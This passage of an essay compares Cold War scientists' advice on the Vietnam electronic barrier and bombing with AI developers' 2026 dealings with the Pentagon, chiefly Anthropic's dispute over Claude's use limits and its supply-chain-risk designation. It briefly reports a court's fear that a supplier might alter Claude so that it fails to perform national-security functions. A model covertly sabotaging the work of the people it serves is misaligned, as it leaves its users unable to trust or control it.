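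| Build an air-supported barrier | Wanted a barrier but had no practical design | Built a changed version and kept bombing | Supplied the design and probably sped up the decision |

The nuclear advice looks like the most successful of the three because the United States never used nuclear weapons in Vietnam. In February 1968 McNamara assured Kistiakowsky and two other senior scientists that using nuclear weapons in South Vietnam was "inconceivable," citing the terrain and other local conditions. William McMillan, Westmoreland's science adviser, told a reporter that June that the weapons did not suit that kind of war. Bridger thinks these statements make it at least plausible that the nuclear study had an effect.

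But anyone familiar with the fighting could have made the same arguments, and McNamara had opposed using nuclear weapons since at least 1964, so the report seems to have matched a view he already held. Dyson claimed little more in his 1979 memoir, writing that the report might have helped opponents of nuclear weapons if Johnson had ever asked his military staff about using them. Preparing for that possibility was worthwhile, but there is no evidence that the report changed policy.

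The advice on bombing was harder to act on than the advice to build a barrier. McNamara could give a general money, a deadline and an order to build the barrier without making anyone else stop their work. To reduce the bombing, Johnson would have had to overrule the chiefs, take missions away from the Air Force and Navy, and accept the political risk of looking weak. In October 1966 the chiefs endorsed the barrier in principle but rejected even a ceiling on the bombing.

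The barrier had not yet been built, so it also had no record of failure. Robert Ginsburgh, who worked for both the Joint Chiefs and the National Security Council, complained to Walt Rostow that the scientists had used a double standard. He thought they would have been "decidedly less enthusiastic" about the barrier if they had judged it as rigorously as the bombing. Bridger finds a similar weakness in the barrier report. The scientists calculated how many moving targets the system would destroy if the enemy did not respond, but they discussed the likely countermeasures without quantifying their effect.

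Ginsburgh's complaint is partly fair. The scientists warned that the North Vietnamese would learn to cope with the first version, perhaps soon, but a hurried official could easily remember the 30 percent kill rate and forget the warning. Ginsburgh was not neutral either, since he thought reducing the bombing would be "a grievous mistake." He objected that the scientists could keep reporting Hanoi's will as unbroken "right up to the moment when Hanoi's leaders change their mind." He was right, but a supporter of the bombing could use the same reasoning to justify continuing it indefinitely.

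The scientists' advice did best when the officials who could act on it already wanted something similar. This could include advice to hold back. McNamara and Johnson already opposed using nuclear weapons, and the United States did not use them. McNamara could order a barrier himself, but he needed Johnson to limit the bombing, and Johnson was only partly persuaded. Three cases are too few to show whether officials' existing wishes mattered more than the kind of advice they received.

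### Science advisers after the barrier

The political scientist Christopher Twomey has argued that the episode marked a decline in civilian scientists' influence on American defense policy. Kistiakowsky said in the spring of 1968 that professional military scientists and people from the aerospace industry and think tanks had largely taken over the Pentagon's advisory work. The same had already happened on the barrier project.

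But the decline had begun earlier. By 1964 the Air Force was drawing more members of its scientific advisory board from industry and military laboratories. In the spring of 1966, several current and former members of the President's Science Advisory Committee called for a broad study of technical problems in Vietnam. Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, suggested that the Pentagon sponsor it because he thought its findings would then get more attention from senior officials and be easier to carry out. The barrier may have sped up the decline by disappointing both scientists and officials, but Hornig doubted the influence of his own office before the summer study began.

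President Nixon abolished the science advisory committee in 1973, along with the White House Office of Science and Technology. The immediate disputes were over missile defense and a proposed supersonic airliner. In 1968 Garwin, a member of the committee, and Hans Bethe had argued in *Scientific American* that an enemy could cheaply overwhelm a missile defense system with decoys. In 1970 Garwin testified to Congress against the airliner and revealed that the committee's own review had reached conclusions that conflicted with Nixon's policy. By contrast, Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser at the time, told Congress that he was "a soldier" bound to support the president's decision on the airliner.

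Nixon also punished dissent through appointments. He withdrew an offer to make Franklin Long, a chemist and critic of missile defense, head of the National Science Foundation. After an outcry, he offered Long the job again, but Long refused. Primack and von Hippel concluded that the White House had abolished the committee because it "was not exploitable enough." Jerome Wiesner thought its abolition merely reflected how little Nixon had listened to his science advisers.

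Vietnam contributed to this distrust, but the committee's members did not lose their positions because of the barrier. The scientists' public campaign against missile defense had a more visible effect than their private advice on the bombing. All four former presidential science advisers testified against Nixon's program in 1970, as did Bethe, Goldberger and Drell. Bridger credits the scientists with turning Congress against it and preparing the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. That may give them too much credit, since the Senate had approved the program's first stage by a single vote in 1969, but the scientists had at least brought its technical weaknesses into public debate.

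Presidents kept using science advisers after 1973. Gerald Ford set up temporary advisory panels, and in 1976 Congress created a new White House science office and an advisory committee, though Jimmy Carter later disbanded the committee. Pielke and Klein (2009) write in *The Rise and Fall of the Science Advisor to the President* that since the Sputnik years the job has been more about coordinating budgets and programs than developing presidential policy. They say the post's early prominence created an "impression of scientists at the center of presidential power." If that impression was exaggerated, science advisers later lost less influence than it appears.

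JASON eventually needed Congress to protect its place at the Pentagon. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) saw the cancellation of JASON's contract that year as part of a wider effort by federal agencies to limit independent advice. The Navy had recently closed its research advisory committee. Congress responded by telling the Defense Department to use JASON "on an ongoing basis," according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020), but the department requested no funding for it.

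## How far does the case apply to AI developers who work with militaries?

Several writers have compared the electronic barrier with the US military's use of AI, though most compare the machines and leave out the scientists. They usually mean Maven, a system that combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one screen and helps officers choose what to strike. As Kevin Baker recounts in *Kill Chain* (2026), the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 so that software could search drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing their company's part in the project. Google gave up the contract, and the data company Palantir took it over. US forces used Maven when they attacked Iran on February 28, 2026.

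### Igloo White and Maven

Baker makes the most detailed comparison. On the first morning of the war, American forces hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. He puts the number of dead at 175 to 180, most of them girls, while the defense analyst Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, puts it at 150. A Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as a military site. Baker blames a targeting process that had become too fast for anyone to check such entries. By 2024 the Army's goal was for about 20 soldiers using Maven to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour:

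3,600 seconds × 20 soldiers ÷ 1,000 decisions = 72 seconds per decision

Baker presents Igloo White as an earlier case of the same failure. He writes that the system's own output was the only measure of its performance and that "nobody outside the system had standing to challenge it." He is largely right about the measurement, but CIA analysts did challenge the system from outside, cutting the Air Force's truck claims by as much as three-quarters. The bombing went on anyway. This is more discouraging than Baker's version, because it suggests that independent checks may change little if the people running a campaign are free to ignore them.

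His argument about speed fits Igloo White less well, because the Air Force's main problem in the first months was difficulty following up its detections, not deciding too quickly.

Baker and The American Conservative both repeat the story that North Vietnamese soldiers hung buckets of urine in trees to fool the sensors. A bucket could fool only a chemical detector, but the main sensors on the trail picked up sound and vibration. The soldiers' use of rocks and branches to clear mines better supports the magazine's broader point that simple methods can defeat expensive technology.

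Other critics treat AI as the latest in a series of supposed miracle weapons. The Nation lists the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam among technologies that failed to achieve American military objectives, and cites Westmoreland's enthusiasm for it. The Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* uses the same example to question a Pentagon plan for swarms of cheap high-tech weapons. Igloo White's record in Laos supports their skepticism, but the sensors helped the Marines at Khe Sanh.

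Arquilla draws a similar distinction between uses of AI. He argues that AI has not made bombing an enemy's homeland any more decisive, and he counts the bombing of North Vietnam among the earlier failures. He is much more hopeful about drones that support troops on the battlefield, as in Ukraine. The scientists' bombing studies are a closer precedent for his argument than the barrier.

### Comparing the people

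Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, comes closer to comparing the advisers themselves. He discusses a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson about Cold War scientists who advised the government, campaigned for arms control in public and worked for weapons makers in private. Matias sees the same pattern in AI policy and recommends asking how people got their inside knowledge and who benefits from their claims.

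One of Wilson's examples is Bethe and Garwin's 1968 article against missile defense. According to Matias's summary, their first draft supported the weapon, the editors of *Scientific American* steered them toward opposing it, and both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time. If so, university posts did not make Cold War advisers as independent as they seemed. But money does little to explain the barrier, since there is no sign in its record that the scientists recommended mines and sensors for profit.

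*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) more directly accuses AI companies and some safety organizations of replacing established safety methods with vague alternatives, and so helping the military adopt AI at lower standards. In 1972, JASON's critics similarly accused famous physicists of making the war respectable. The physicists' prestige probably had more effect on how easily McNamara could defend the barrier than on whether he started it.

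### What a supplier controls

An AI company has a different relationship with the military from that of a group of professors who wrote a report:

| | The scientists of 1966 | An AI company in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What they provide | A design, then advice | A model that the military uses every day |
| Hold over its use | A spoken promise from McNamara | Contract terms, updates and withdrawal |
| Money at stake | Consulting fees | Military contracts and other customers' business |
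| Who employs the experts | Mostly universities | The supplier |
| Possible replacements | Engineers from laboratories and contractors | Rival companies' models |

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested how much leverage a supplier has. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared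 Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

Emil Michael, the official in charge of the Pentagon's AI work, objected that a military could not make plans that depended on a supplier's permission. He said Anthropic had offered exceptions for particular uses, but he could not predict everything the department might want to do with AI over the next 20 years (quoted in Kyrylenko 2026). A company's limits are also open to a democratic objection. Brown and colleagues complained in 1972 that JASON's members made choices for people who could not question them, and company executives who set these limits do the same.

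Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that he reviewed the existing contracts after taking over the AI portfolio and that he faulted the Biden administration officials who signed the first ones. Kistiakowsky had relied on McNamara's word alone, and he lost his influence when McNamara left. A written contract outlasts an official's term, but a successor can still find its conditions unacceptable.

Anthropic went to court, which would have been of no use to an adviser in 1967 over a broken promise. The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in California found one of them unlawful because the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its criticism. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department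 reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions." The majority therefore accepted the supplier's power to change its product as a reason for excluding the supplier. The JASON scientists never had that power over the barrier.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The company argued that the ruling left American businesses open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

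### How easily can the military switch?

A developer's threat to withdraw a model is weaker when the military needs the model less. Baker says the Pentagon signed a replacement contract with OpenAI within hours of blacklisting Anthropic, and that swapping one language model for another often only requires changing settings. But the Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Claude, which suggests that some of the work was harder. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that American forces used Anthropic's technology in the strikes on Iran hours after President Donald Trump banned it.

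Accounts differ on how important Claude was to those strikes. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that commanders used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Baker argues that older software for analyzing images and combining sensor data found the targets, and that the language model summarized documents and answered questions. If he is right, losing Claude would hardly have slowed the campaign.

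On either account, Anthropic's two limits apparently did not cover what happened in Iran. The campaign was not domestic surveillance, and Arquilla says that people still decided to strike the school. Full compliance with the contract would not have prevented the strike. McNamara's promise to Kistiakowsky had a similar gap, since it covered the bombing of the North but not how the services used mines and sensors elsewhere.

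The Pentagon has since made itself less dependent on any one company. Kane and Chaudhry report that on May 1 it raised the number of advanced AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes designing military systems so that suppliers can be replaced and the state keeps control whatever a supplier does. JASON's physicists similarly became replaceable once General Starbird had his own engineers.

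### Money and jobs

Anthropic risked more than its own Pentagon contract, because defense contractors also had to stop using Claude for Pentagon work. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the commercial cost as significant but notes that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store as OpenAI accepted a Pentagon deal. Consumers may have rewarded the refusal. Such support would give a company with many customers some protection that a specialized weapons maker lacks, although a brief surge in downloads is weak evidence of lasting revenue.

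JASON members could stop working for the Pentagon and keep their salaries, while an engineer at an AI company who refuses military work may have to find another job. Employees have more power when they act together, as the 2018 protest at Google showed. But Google's withdrawal did not stop Project Maven, because Palantir built the system that the protesters had feared. Starbird's engineers could likewise have carried on if the barrier committee had resigned together.

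Company staff protested again in 2026, when nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that some employees of both companies also supported Anthropic in court. Unlike the physicists outside JASON who had protested against its members, these employees were defending a competitor's right to refuse.

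### Who can see how the military uses it?

Today's commanders have their own plans for AI, as the armed services did for the barrier, and a supplier may learn little about those plans. According to Mathews (2026), the Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir, so another company's software stood between Anthropic and many of its model's users. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reports that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the seizure of Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president.

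Outsiders know even less. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that sets out how Claude should behave, but *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* points out that it does not govern the models deployed to the Defense Department. Citizens who read it do not learn which of its rules apply to military users.

Even so, the argument over Anthropic's terms was far more public than the scientists' case in the 1960s. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the Pentagon openly. Newspapers reported the refusal and the company's two limits during the dispute, and judges issued opinions within months. Kistiakowsky, by contrast, had kept quiet, and the scientists' verdict on the bombing stayed secret for almost five years.

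The Pentagon's capacity to supervise AI has not kept up with its use of the technology. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports an October finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions as of February. It may have hired more people since, but the demands on it have grown. A strategy issued in January requires the department to adopt advanced models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has not added enough testing facilities, staff or legal capacity to match its larger number of suppliers. The Brennan Center reports sharp cuts to weapons testing and to work on the risk of civilian harm.

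A company that wants to know whether the military is respecting the limits it set depends on someone inside the government to collect the evidence. The JASON scientists depended on the same kind of help when they asked for truck counts before the military dropped the first mines.

### Which inference does the evidence favor?

One reading of the events of 2026 is that working with a military without controlling how it uses the technology leads to the same result as the barrier. The military takes the useful technology, rejects the conditions and finds another supplier if the first one objects. The replacement contract with OpenAI and the appeals court's ruling support this reading. A more hopeful reading is that suppliers have leverage the scientists lacked. The Pentagon would have had little reason to fight so hard over two restrictions it thought were meaningless, and Anthropic won one of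 its two cases.

OpenAI's agreement is evidence for both readings. *AI vs. the pentagon* says the company announced the same two limits as Anthropic but let the Pentagon define what counted as lawful and as mass surveillance. At least on paper, the Pentagon accepted limits that it had just punished Anthropic for demanding, but whether they restrict anything depends on the Pentagon's definitions.

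Small Wars Journal cites the quick change of supplier to argue that companies should stay involved, since the government will still need the work done and may give it to competitors with weaker commitments. Foley and Ruderman made much the same case for JASON in 1972, when they said that military research would continue without it. But if a competitor can readily replace a company that refuses, it can also replace one that stays and threatens to leave, which weakens the threat. Staying could still help if the company can make the product safer or notice misuse, but it would then be relying on persuasion, as the JASON scientists did.

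The pessimistic inference would gain support if audits found that the military had used models for purposes their contracts excluded, or had defined the limits so narrowly that they ruled out nothing it wanted to do. It would also gain support if commanders could switch models within days without losing anything they needed, or if records showed that eight suppliers had gradually accepted "any lawful use".

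The best evidence that AI developers have leverage over how militaries use their models would be a planned operation that commanders changed or dropped because of a supplier's terms, and did not later carry out with another company's model. A contract clause alone would not be enough. Long delays in replacing a withdrawn model would also help, as would several competitors holding to the same limits. Much of this evidence would be classified, so an investigation by an inspector general or a congressional committee with access to the operational records would probably provide better evidence than the companies' statements.
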